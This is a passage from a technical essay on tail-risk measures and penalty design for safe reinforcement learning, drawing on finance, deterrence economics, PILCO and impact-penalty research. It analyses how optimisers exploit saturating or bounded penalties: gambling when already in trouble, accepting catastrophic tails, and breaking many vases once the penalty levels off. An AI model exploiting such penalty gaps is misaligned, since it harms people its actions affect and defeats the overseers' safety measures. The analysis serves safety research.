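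*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) notes that entropic risk is not coherent either. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes, doubling the cost more than triples the entropic risk at β = 0.01, from 15.9 to 49.4.

Cont and colleagues prove that a risk measure cannot be both subadditive and robust if it is a weighted average of the VaRs at all levels u between 0 and 1. CVaR is one such average, with equal weight on every level up to α and none beyond. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weight never increases with u, so that the worst losses, near u = 0, count at least as much as any others. Its estimate from sorted data is robust only if the weight is zero near u = 0 and near u = 1, so that the most extreme observations do not count. No measure can meet both conditions, because a weight that starts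 at zero and never increases is zero everywhere, and the weights have to add up to 1.

Here, an estimator is robust in the statistician Frank Hampel's strict sense if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. The Lévy distance measures these changes, and it counts moving a thousandth of the probability as a change of at most a thousandth, however far it moves. Even the ordinary mean is not robust by this standard.

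Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, extend the conflict to all coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, under a mild technical condition. If a share ε of the probability moves to a loss κ, then

new risk ≥ (1 − ε) × old risk + ε × κ.

Since κ can be arbitrarily large, an arbitrarily small contamination can raise the risk by any amount. Shapiro and Li present this as a weakness in the statistical sense, though they mention that some authors consider it an advantage. For a safety penalty, the same inequality guarantees that a coherent measure assigns at least εκ, the expected loss, to a chance ε of a catastrophe of size κ, so the penalty cannot level off as κ grows.

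Cont and colleagues propose a robust alternative that averages the VaRs between two levels, α₁ and α₂, and leaves out the most extreme fraction α₁ of outcomes. They also suggest averaging the VaRs at a short list of levels. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) uses the first measure, calls it range value at risk, and describes it as close to VaR when the range is narrow and close to CVaR when it is wide.

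If the recorded harm in one of the policy's ten bad episodes out of 100 rises from 100 to 10,000, the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 100 to 1,090, while the range value at risk between 0.01 and 0.1 stays at 100. The range value at risk is the better measure if a faulty sensor produced the 10,000, but it misses most of the harm if the episode was real.

The range measure also counts as robust even when a single outlier can move it substantially, because the definition concerns what happens as the sample grows. If α₁ is far smaller than one over the number of scenarios in a sample, the measure gives practically the same figure as CVaR on that sample, and one outlier moves it almost as much.

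Cont and colleagues think subadditivity is the requirement to give up. They cite Danielsson and colleagues, who found VaR subadditive in most practical applications, and Ibragimov and Walden, who showed that spreading very heavy-tailed risks can increase the danger. In *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) report that for independent losses with the same power-law tail, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail exactly when the tail index is at least 1. The estimates that Chen and Wang collected for nuclear accidents and cyber losses are below 1, where CVaR is infinite and so offers no alternative. These arguments are weaker for rare, discrete failures. Two robots that each have an accident in 6 per cent of episodes are more like the two bonds than a portfolio of shares.

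### How much robustness CVaR gives up

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to Hampel's definition itself. Two distributions can be very close in the Lévy distance and have completely different tails. However heavy a distribution's tail, some distribution with a strict maximum loss is arbitrarily close to it. A measure that must have nearly equal values for two such distributions cannot depend on the tail. The paper cites the financial crisis as a demonstration of the harm done by misjudging tails.

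They place risk measures on a scale of robustness instead of dividing them into robust and non-robust. Their distance between distributions includes the difference in an average such as E[|L|^p], so adding a tiny chance of an enormous loss no longer counts as a small change. For convex measures, which include every coherent measure, the index of robustness is 1/p, where p is the lowest power (at least 1) such that the measure is finite whenever E[|L|^p] is. CVaR has an index of 1, the same as the mean and the highest a convex measure can have. Entropic risk has an index of 0, because no finite p is enough to guarantee that it is finite, and VaR has an index of infinity.

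Emmer and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. CVaR is continuous in this distance, and the minimum formula shows that it changes by at most the Wasserstein distance divided by α. Wang, Xu and Ma (2021) go further in *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* and bound how much noise in the data can shift the distribution of the estimates.

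These results do not make CVaR more resistant to a misplaced decimal point. Moving one of 1,000 scenarios from 9 million to 20 million dollars changes the Lévy distance by 0.001 and the Wasserstein distance by 11,000 dollars. Dividing 11,000 by an α of 0.01 shows that the CVaR can shift by up to 1.1 million dollars, about the same as before. The results show that CVaR is stable against many small errors and against rare errors of limited size, but they do not cover a rare error of unlimited size, which is where a cap helps most.

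Emmer and colleagues reply more directly that large losses in finance and insurance "are not outliers or measurement errors, but facts". They add that insurers may well monitor large claims more accurately than small ones, and that CVaR was introduced to remedy VaR's lack of sensitivity to risk. On this view, CVaR is meant to have an unbounded influence function. The argument depends on someone checking the large values, as an insurer does before it pays. Someone probably checks a collision that stops a physical robot, but usually nobody checks a penalty of 10,000 among millions of simulated episodes.

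Regulators use different tail risk measures. *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced VaR with expected shortfall for market risk, and that the European Union is due to start enforcing the change in January 2027. European insurance rules still use VaR.

Another option is to keep CVaR as the target and limit the effect of extreme readings only on its estimate. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) study an estimator that caps each loss at a level B, which rises with the number of observations n. They assume a bound M on the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ, with λ at most 1, and set B = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). With λ = 1, four times as much data doubles the cap. The cap limits the effect of a single extreme reading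 while data are scarce, and the error from capping real losses shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. For data that an adversary has partly corrupted, they combine this truncation with a median-of-means step, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, but some error from the corruption remains however much data there is.

They also prove that, with heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can make plain CVaR minimisation choose the wrong option, even when one option has a clearly lower true CVaR than the rest. The chance of this shrinks only as a power of the sample size. If an engineer runs 1,000 episodes of each of two policies and compares the worst 1 per cent, the comparison relies on ten episodes from each, and one of those can decide the result.

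## What an optimiser does where the penalty is flat

A robust estimator doesn't change the data, but a saturating penalty changes which policy training selects, and so which outcomes occur. A cap should therefore be judged by the behaviour it encourages as well as the outliers it removes. Economists have studied this kind of response in criminal law and financial regulation for decades.

### Marginal deterrence

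In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) argues that a society does not set every punishment as high as it can because offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. Harsher punishment can deter crime without more police. If courts convict one offender in ten, doubling a $1,000 fine raises an offender's expected cost from $100 to $200. But a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000, and if minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no legal reason to stop at assault. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence," Stigler writes, and he concludes that expected penalties must rise with the offender's gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit.

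A robot arm with an indicator penalty has the same incentive as Stigler's thief. Suppose the arm is about to hit someone and can no longer avoid contact, though it can still brake. If the penalty is 1 for any contact, braking doesn't reduce it, and if braking also delays the task, the arm scores highest by continuing at full speed. If the penalty were proportional to the force of the blow, braking would reduce it.

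Stigler also notes that if each theft carries a 10 per cent chance of detection, ten thefts carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one conviction, while one theft ten times as large carries only a 10 per cent chance. He sees this as a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums, although he expects the police to try harder when the sum is large. Indicator costs in reinforcement learning have the same weakness without the extra policing. They count violations, so a policy can lower its total by committing fewer but worse violations.

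However, the marginal penalty need not equal the marginal harm. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) model people who choose among levels of a harmful activity, where the authorities monitor all levels equally but can punish them differently. In their model, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, the penalty may need to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. These costs have no direct counterpart in a training objective, where increasing a penalty only means changing a number.

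### Gambles under a saturating penalty

The thief and the robot arm both know what will happen. When outcomes are uncertain, a system can also lower its expected penalty by gambling. Jensen's inequality compares the average penalty with the penalty on the average. If the deviation D has mean μ, then

E[p(D)] ≥ p(μ) if p is convex, and E[p(D)] ≤ p(μ) if p is concave.

A penalty is convex if its slope never falls and concave if its slope never rises. Under a convex penalty, such as the quadratic, the expected penalty for a gamble is at least as large as the penalty for a guaranteed deviation equal to the gamble's mean, and under a concave penalty it is at most as large. A linear penalty is both convex and concave, so the two are always equal.

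No saturating penalty can be convex everywhere. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, and a tangent with a positive slope rises without limit, so a convex penalty that increases at all is unbounded. Every saturating penalty therefore penalises some gambles less, on average, than it penalises their mean deviation. With a linear penalty capped at 5, a guaranteed deviation of 5 receives a penalty of 5, while an even chance of 0 or 10 receives an expected penalty of 2.5.

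A smooth example comes from PILCO, a method for teaching robots new movements from very little data. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give it the cost

c(d) = 1 − exp(−d² / 2s²),

where d is the distance from the target and s sets the width of the curve. The cost is roughly quadratic near the target and approaches 1 far away. Its slope increases until d = s and falls from there on, so the curve is convex within one width of the target and concave beyond it. A certain deviation of 3s costs 0.989. An even gamble between 2s and 4s has the same mean but costs about 0.932, the average of 0.865 and 0.9997. Under a quadratic penalty the certain deviation would be cheaper, at 9s² compared with 10s² for the gamble.

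Changing the gamble's worse outcome from 4s to a million s raises the expected penalty by less than 0.0002, because the penalty at 4s is already almost 1. Even a one-in-twelve chance of 2s, with an arbitrarily large deviation otherwise, has a lower expected penalty than a certain 3s. A system that minimises the expected penalty would therefore give up a bad but limited outcome for a small chance of a slightly better one, however large the deviation if the gamble fails.

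An unbounded penalty can encourage gambling too if its slope falls. The log Huber penalty is 1 + 2 log d for a deviation d above 1, so a certain deviation of 10 has a penalty of 5.6, while an even chance of 1 or 19 has an expected penalty of only 3.9. But the size of the bad outcome matters here, and if it exceeds 100, the gamble has a higher expected penalty than the certain 10. A convex penalty removes the incentive to gamble altogether, while an unbounded one only ensures that a bad enough outcome outweighs any fixed chance of a good one.

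### Why PILCO uses a saturating cost

Deisenroth and colleagues chose a saturating cost for PILCO, which learns a model of how a robot moves, predicts where a policy would take it, and adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost. Classical control usually uses a quadratic cost, but they found that a quadratic tends to be dominated by the worst deviation along a predicted path. Early in learning, PILCO has only a few seconds of movement data and its predictions are very uncertain, so the worst predicted deviation gives little information about how to improve the policy.

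The saturating cost also makes the robot explore. PILCO represents each prediction as a Gaussian distribution, for which the expected cost has an exact formula. In one dimension, with the centre of the prediction at a distance μ from the target and a standard deviation of σ,

E[c] = 1 − (s / √(s² + σ²)) · exp(−μ² / 2(s² + σ²)).

The expected cost is lowest at σ = 0 if μ is at most s, and at σ² = μ² − s² if μ is larger than s. In the second case, the prediction with the lowest expected cost gets wider as its centre moves further away.

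| Standard deviation of the prediction | PILCO cost, centre at 0.5s | PILCO cost, centre at 3s | Quadratic cost, centre at 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.989 | 9s² |
| s | 0.336 | 0.925 | 10s² |
| 3s | 0.688 | 0.798 | 18s² |

Far from the target, the policies with the lowest expected penalty are therefore those whose results the model predicts poorly. When the robot tries one, it collects data where the model is weak, which makes the next predictions more certain. The robot thus explores without a separate rule for exploration. Close to the target, it instead keeps to movements it can predict.

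One of PILCO's test tasks was to swing up a pendulum attached to a cart and balance it upright. In simulation, PILCO succeeded in about 95 per cent of test runs after 15 to 20 seconds of experience, at least ten times faster than any other learning method in the comparison. On a real cart it needed 17.5 seconds. The cost function alone does not explain this speed, since several of the slower methods used similar costs. When Deisenroth and colleagues kept the cost but removed the model's uncertainty about its predictions, the success rate fell from 94.5 per cent to zero. The predicted paths were then essentially arbitrary and ended far from the target, where the cost is nearly flat and gives no direction for improvement. A spread-out prediction avoids this because part of it reaches the region where the cost still varies.

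In the simulated version, the pendulum is half a metre long and the width s is 0.25 metres. When the pendulum hangs straight down, its tip is a metre from the target, or four widths, and the penalty is 0.9997. Every attempt starts there, so trying something wild can add almost nothing to the penalty. The deviation measures how much of the task remains undone, and the robot can try again after a failed attempt.

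If the deviation measures harm instead, the same preference is dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot has started to skid, and every option whose outcome it can predict well ends with moderate damage. Under a saturating penalty, a manoeuvre with an unpredictable result may have the lowest expected penalty, because avoiding damage would lower the penalty while causing extra damage would barely raise it. The system would take its greatest risks when it was already in trouble, in the situations its model covered worst. This holds only if such manoeuvres are available and the possible damage extends into the flat part of the curve. A cap set above the worst damage the robot could physically do would have no effect.

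### Investors with a limit on VaR

Financial economists have worked out what an optimiser does under a similar flat rule. The rule limits value at risk, which amounts to capping the average of an indicator penalty. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study a risk-averse investor who must keep the probability of ending below some floor, such as 90 per cent of initial wealth, at or below α.

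In good market states, the limit has no direct effect. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough protection to end exactly at the floor. The investor leaves the worst states, up to a total probability of α, unprotected. Failing in those states is the cheapest way to comply, because protection costs the most there and the limit allows failure with probability α. The choice of which states to leave unprotected does not depend on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk.

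Paying for protection in the moderate states also leaves the investor less money for the worst ones, so they lose more in a crash than someone with the same preferences and no limit. Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected size of extreme losses is at least as large with the limit as without it. In the cases they computed, losses in the worst states were 1 to 10 per cent larger than without risk management.

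The limit also leads the investor to gamble along the way. When the market has fallen far enough that reaching the floor is uncertain, the best strategy is to hold more stocks than an unrestricted investor would. A rebound would bring wealth back to the floor, and if prices keep falling, the investor ends up in one of the states where the limit allows wealth to be below it. The investor is averse to risk throughout and is still hurt by further losses, but gambles because the limit treats all shortfalls below the floor alike.

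Basak and Shapiro compare this rule with a limit on the expected shortfall, which grows in proportion to the distance below the floor. Under the shortfall limit, the investor buys partial protection in the worst states, ends up with more wealth there than an unrestricted investor, and never holds more stocks than an unrestricted investor would. For an investor with logarithmic utility, α of 5 per cent and an expected shortfall of at most 1 per cent of initial wealth, losses in the worst states were 1.9 times as large under the VaR limit as under the shortfall limit over three months, and about 5 times as large over a year. Across their table, the ratio ranges from almost 1, for cautious investors with short horizons, to 16. Most of the difference arises because the shortfall limit reduces these losses, since the VaR limit makes them only slightly larger than they would be with no limit.

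How often someone checks the limit may change the result. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) object that earlier models are either static or inconsistent over time. In their own model, the trader must satisfy a VaR limit that is re-evaluated as the portfolio changes, and they find that the concerns about greater risk-taking and extreme losses no longer apply. A limit over a short period ahead works much like a cap on position size, because large positions make losses above the threshold more likely. Basak and Shapiro, however, report that their main results survive when the limit applies repeatedly. The two papers disagree about whether repetition alone changes the result, which seems to depend on whether the trader can build up a dangerous position between checks.

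*Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that if prices can jump suddenly, the investor moves towards protecting against all bad states, which eases the problem that Basak and Shapiro found. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the VaR limit. For an AI system, frequent checks should help most when danger builds gradually, as it does when a vehicle gains speed. They help less with a single irreversible action, which is over before the next check.

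### Robustness under optimisation

Cont and colleagues counted VaR's insensitivity to extreme losses in its favour. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, object that such comparisons apply VaR and CVaR to the same portfolio. Firms optimise their portfolios for whichever measure the regulator chooses, so the two measures would apply to different portfolios. A comparison should therefore test whether a portfolio optimised for a measure still has about the same measured risk when the firm's model of the world is slightly wrong.

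They set up a simple market in which a firm receives money for taking on losses. It must raise at least a fixed amount, and it chooses how much to lose in each possible case so as to make its measured risk as small as possible. They solve three versions of this problem:

- The firm can take on any losses or gains.
- The firm's loss in each case must lie between zero and the value of an underlying random loss, such as the fall in a stock.
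- The firm's loss in each case must lie between zero and a fixed maximum m.

With no restriction on losses, minimising VaR has no solution. The firm can promise ever larger payments in a fraction α of cases and use the proceeds to guarantee itself ever larger gains in the rest. VaR does not count the promised payments, so it falls without limit. With either restriction, the firm takes the largest loss allowed in the fraction α of cases where it is paid most for doing so, and keeps its losses low in all the others.

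In a small example, an insurer must raise 30 by selling cover, and no payout can exceed 100. One scenario has a probability of 1 per cent, and customers pay 20 times the expected payout for cover against it. For all other scenarios they pay about 0.81 times the expected payout. Each contract below raises exactly 30, and α is 0.1.

| Contract | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 30 in every case | 30 | 30 |
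| Pay 100 in a tenth of cases, including the rare scenario, and 3.75 otherwise | 3.75 | 100 |
| Pay 100 in the rare scenario only, and 12.5 otherwise | 12.5 | 21.25 |

An insurer that minimises VaR would choose to pay 100 in a tenth of cases. Its VaR is 3.75 only if the true probability of those cases is no more than 10 per cent. If it is 10.1 per cent, the VaR is 100. An insurer that minimises CVaR would pay 100 only in the rare scenario. If that scenario has a probability of 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the insurer's CVaR rises from 21.25 to about 22.1.

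Embrechts and colleagues prove the general result. They call a measure robust for a given problem if at least one optimal portfolio's measured risk changes only slightly when the true losses differ slightly from the modelled ones. Under weak conditions, VaR is not robust in any of the three problems, even if every modelled loss is accurate to within a tiny amount. This is because the optimal portfolio's loss jumps to its large value exactly at the edge of the fraction α, so a small shift can push more cases over that edge.

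CVaR generally passes. With unrestricted losses, it has an optimal portfolio only if no case pays more than 1/α times the fair price for a loss. That portfolio is a constant loss, which model errors cannot affect. With a fixed maximum loss, CVaR passes under every measure of model error they consider. If the maximum is instead the underlying random loss, the result requires a measure of error that accounts for the size of losses. Otherwise a tiny probability of an enormous loss would count as a small error, and minimising CVaR could be as unreliable as minimising VaR. They warn that this matters in practice when losses have an infinite mean.

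The fixed maximum m limits the loss itself, as a torque limiter limits the force a robot arm can apply. A capped penalty stops counting harm beyond the cap but does not limit the harm that can occur, so these results for bounded losses do not support capping the penalty.

In lecture slides on the same work, *Robustness issues on regulatory risk measures*, Wang (2018) compares these results with the traditional ones. The traditional standard ranks range value at risk above VaR, and VaR above CVaR, but VaR does very badly under optimisation. Wang also questions whether the traditional standard is desirable. A loss of n² with probability 1/n becomes rarer as n grows, but its expected size, n, increases. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the VaR is 0 and the CVaR is ten million. A measure that is robust in the traditional sense has to treat this sequence as approaching no loss, which Wang thinks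 may be reasonable for a firm's internal management but less so for regulation.

But nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately. Wang quotes evidence to the British Parliament about a stress test at the bank HBOS. An outside adviser had put the chance of a certain event at one in 100,000 years, and the bank submitted one in 10,000. The event happened a year and a half later. An error of that size would also distort CVaR, but a portfolio optimised for VaR places its largest losses in the cases whose estimated probability is low enough to ignore, so it depends on the least reliable estimates. Embrechts and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the failure of many large banks' strategies before the financial crisis, though their results are mathematical and do not test this explanation.

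A firm that protects VaR against model error still takes the gamble. Embrechts and colleagues also consider a firm that minimises the worst VaR among all models within a small distance of its own. If the maximum loss is fixed, and under some further conditions, VaR then passes their test. The firm leaves a safety margin, so a slight model error no longer puts too many losses above the VaR threshold. But it still takes the maximum loss with a small probability, and Embrechts and colleagues consider that portfolio highly undesirable.

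CVaR does not rule out such portfolios either. In both restricted problems, its optimal portfolio has much the same form as VaR's and can include the largest allowed loss in some cases. The proven difference between the two measures is in their sensitivity to model error, although CVaR does count the large losses in full. In the insurance example, CVaR at α = 0.1 weights a unit of loss in the worst tenth of cases ten times as heavily as the mean does. Customers pay twenty times the fair price for cover against the rare scenario, so the insurer sells as much of it as it can. If they paid only nine times the fair price, the insurer would minimise CVaR by paying 30 in every case.

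## How fast a penalty must grow relative to the reward

A penalty restrains a system only if it grows faster than what the system gains by going further, so having no upper bound is not enough. CVaR has no upper bound, yet the insurer that minimised it still sold as much cover as it could against the rare scenario, because the price outweighed the measured risk.

Suppose a system can work at any scale s from 0 to 100, and its reward and deviation both equal s. Training then maximises s − λ p(s), where p is the penalty and λ is its weight. The table gives the best scale for three penalties as λ falls.

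| Penalty | λ = 21 | λ = 19 | λ = 1.1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, capped at 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Quadratic | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 50 |

If the scale had no maximum, the capped penalty would allow unlimited expansion at every weight, and the linear penalty would allow it at every weight below 1. Under the quadratic penalty, the best scale is 1/(2λ), which is finite for any positive weight λ because the ratio of penalty to reward grows without limit as s increases.

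This condition depends on the reward as much as on the penalty. If the reward grew like s², a quadratic penalty would be as all-or-nothing as the linear one is here. If the reward could never exceed 1, even the very slow log Huber penalty would be enough for deviations that are certain. At a weight of 0.1, it would rule out any above 90. But for a deviation with a one-in-fifty chance, the same penalty would outweigh the reward only above 10¹⁰⁸.

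### A bounded goal and an unbounded penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set up their objective with this in mind. They want a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without changing much else in the world. The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u scores the goal, R measures the AI's impact and μ is a weight. They ask for a bounded u, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, so that the AI cannot accept a large impact in return for a still larger gain. R should have no bound.

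Their measures of R compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it never came on. Any action at all rearranges countless particles, so they describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and their first candidate for the impact is

R = the maximum over all cells of |P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if it is off)|.

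Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this R is bounded and the penalty cannot exceed μ. A bounded penalty can still be enough if the goal is bounded too. If u lies between 0 and 1 and μ is 100, no gain in u can justify an R above 0.01. Safety then depends on whether an R of 0.01 means little harm.

R may stay tiny even when the AI changes the world completely, because there are so many cells. Suppose that with the AI off, no cell has a probability above one in a billion. An AI could remake the world but leave the recorded details to chance, so that still no cell had a probability above one in a billion. Because R is the largest difference in any one cell's probability, it would be at most one in a billion, even if the two sets of possible worlds did not overlap at all. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum might work. Defining R as half the sum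 of the differences over all cells would detect this case, since R would be 1, but R could never exceed 1.

Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong and Levinstein consider the KL divergence, which has no ceiling. They reject it because the AI is certainly on in one set of worlds and certainly off in the other, which makes the divergence infinite whatever the AI does. An infinite penalty on every option cannot rank them. They suggest trying bounded divergences instead, which gives up the unbounded R they began with. (KL and chi-squared divergences between policies raise the same question of growth, without this particular difficulty.)

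The weight μ is also hard to set. The obvious method is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) add in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that tuning with a fixed step size might always skip the useful range.

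The table above shows one way this can happen. Under the capped penalty, the best scale goes from 0 to 100 as λ passes 20, and no weight produces anything in between. Under the quadratic penalty, halving the weight only doubles the scale. But faster growth does not remove the other causes. Armstrong and Levinstein think that in many cases any useful action would have a large impact, because people would notice it, report it and react to it. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty counts the mass of its waste but not its toxicity. Even if the penalty squared the mass, the plant would still stand idle at a high weight and might still release poison at a low one.

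### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) made the idea of an impact penalty testable. It starts from a common measure, unreachability, which is 1 minus the agent's ability to get back to a baseline state, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Any irreversible action raises this measure to its maximum of 1, so it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

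Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one:

d = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more states the agent has cut itself off from, the larger d becomes. In one of their tests, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route under every baseline, and agents with relative reachability took the safe one.

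But relative reachability is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is bounded by 1 as well, and it can approach that bound quickly. Imagine a room of vases that the agent can break but not mend. At first it can still reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Each break halves the number of combinations within reach, so after k breaks

d = 1 − 2^(−k).

One broken vase gives a penalty of 0.5, two give 0.75, and ten give 0.999. The total penalty is the same if the agent breaks them one at a time and each step counts separately.

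If each broken vase saves time worth a reward of 1 and the weight on d is 10, breaking one vase brings a penalty of 5 and leaves the agent 4 worse off. Breaking nine still leaves it about 1 worse off, but breaking ten puts it slightly ahead, and breaking twenty leaves it 10 ahead. The agent would therefore spare all the vases if nine were in its way and break them all if twenty were. Raising the weight to 100 moves the break-even point to about 100 vases. The box test could not have shown this with only one box. A penalty based on the logarithm of the share of states still within reach would grow in proportion to k, as the reward does, and one based on the square of that logarithm would grow faster than the reward.

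Krakovna and colleagues also tested a related measure, attainable utility, which averages the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. This measure is still bounded, but its ceiling is higher. If each goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent per step, no change can exceed 100.

### Traders who ignore large losses

CVaR has no ceiling, but mathematical finance shows how it can still fail. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies traders for whom further losses matter less and less. (This is John Armstrong, not the Stuart Armstrong of the low-impact paper.) That attitude can be rational, because a trader who ruins a bank loses a job and a reputation, and would lose no more if the bank's losses were twice as large. A learning system is in a similar position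 if an accident ends the episode, since the most it can lose is the reward it would have collected afterwards.

In many standard market models, a limit on CVaR provably does not lower the best expected utility available to a trader whose dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. The proof uses bets that lose an amount z with a tiny probability ε and pay a fixed gain otherwise. If ε shrinks and z grows so that εz stays constant, the loss's contribution to CVaR also stays constant, but the trader's expected dislike of the loss shrinks to zero. In these markets, the amount others pay the trader to bear the loss rises without limit relative to its probability, and that income funds an ever larger gain.

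In a later paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020), they trace the failure to a single property of all coherent measures, which is that they scale with position size. Doubling a bet doubles its measured risk, so if a bet costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less and has some chance of a gain, a trader can add any multiple of it to a portfolio without raising the portfolio's measured risk. They prove that a limit on a coherent measure fails to restrain the worst-case trader, who counts gains in full and ignores losses, if and only if the market contains such a bet.

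Consider a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 3 with probability 0.01. Prices in this market give the losing state a weight of 0.25, far above its true probability, because people pay heavily for protection against it. The price of the bet is therefore 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. The worst 5 per cent of cases consist of the 1 per cent that lose 3 and another 4 per cent that win 1, so the CVaR is (0.03 − 0.04)/0.05 = −0.2. The negative sign means that the bet makes a profit on average even across this worst 5 per cent.

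| Size of the bet | Loss if it fails | Mean gain | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.96 | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.6 | −2 | 9 |
| 100 | 300 | 96 | −20 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 960 | −200 | 90,000 |

The bet passes a CVaR limit at any size. If CVaR were used as a penalty, it would even reward the trader for making the bet larger. A limit of 9 on the expected squared loss caps the size of the bet at 10.

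A stricter CVaR limit would also constrain this bet, whose CVaR at α = 0.01 is 3 per unit. Armstrong and Brigo show that in a complete market, where traders can buy any pattern of payoffs, a CVaR limit fails if some states have a price weight of at least 1/α times their probability. At α = 0.05, the limit fails here because the ratio is 0.25/0.01 = 25 and 1/α is 20. If the price weight were 0.15, the ratio would be 15. A bet with a price of zero would then have to risk about 5.7 to win 1, and its CVaR would be positive.

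How often such bets exist depends on which assets can be traded. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, the ratio has no upper limit, so lowering α never helps. If all assets have normally distributed returns, a CVaR limit at α = 0.01 fails only if the extra return per unit of risk is above 2.665, a level Armstrong and Brigo call unrealistic over a year or less. For real options on the S&P 500 index, whether the limit failed depended heavily on the probability model. Under some reasonable models with fat tails, it failed even at very low α.

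A limit based on a steeper penalty works much better, provided that the disutility of a loss, divided by the size of the loss, grows without bound. Raising the loss to any power above 1 is enough, even 1.01. Armstrong and Brigo prove this for finite-dimensional linear markets, which have a finite list of assets that anyone can buy or sell in any quantity at a fixed price. In these markets, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a free bet that might win and can never lose. Any other bet has some chance of a loss, and as the trader enlarges it, the expected disutility grows faster than the gain and eventually exceeds the limit. In an earlier paper, they find that limits of this kind can also work in complete markets, where the trader has infinitely many payoffs to choose from, under fairly modest conditions.

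But a penalty can grow too fast. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, the expected squared loss is infinite for a bet of any size, so a limit on it would forbid even the smallest bet. Raising losses to the power 1.2 instead gives a finite expectation and still satisfies the condition. With an index of 1 or less, as in Chen and Wang's estimates for nuclear accidents, no power above 1 has a finite expectation, which is one reason to consider finite penalties for failure.

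The theorems also assume that the trader can multiply any bet at the same price. A robot arm cannot multiply its risks this way because it has a top speed. A software agent that can open more accounts or launch more copies of itself comes closer to meeting the assumption.

### Checking the risk at every moment

These results cover only limits on the final outcome, but in practice risk managers check positions every day. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies throughout. At each moment, the risk manager computes the VaR or CVaR of the loss over a short window ahead, assuming the position doesn't change.

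A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the size of a position if CVaR is measured over a short enough window. Over a window of length Δ, the average gain is proportional to Δ and the random fluctuations to √Δ, so when Δ is small enough the fluctuations dominate and CVaR is positive. CVaR also doubles when the position doubles, so the largest allowed position is the limit divided by the CVaR of one unit.

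With interest rates near zero and α = 0.01, the position has a cap as long as the asset's Sharpe ratio (its average excess return divided by its volatility) is below 2.665/√Δ, where Δ is the window length in years. The threshold is 2.665 for a one-year window and about 42 in annual terms for a window of one trading day, far above the ratio of any ordinary investment. So a measure that grows only linearly can restrain even a trader who ignores large losses, provided that the checks are strict enough relative to the asset's performance.

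The protection disappears again if the trader can buy derivatives. A digital option pays a fixed amount if a specified event happens. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader could keep rolling over risky digital options that satisfy a CVaR limit at every moment and still reach any level of utility. The limit worked for stocks because large losses required large positions, but an option can produce a rare, enormous loss within a single window.

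### Capping the reward

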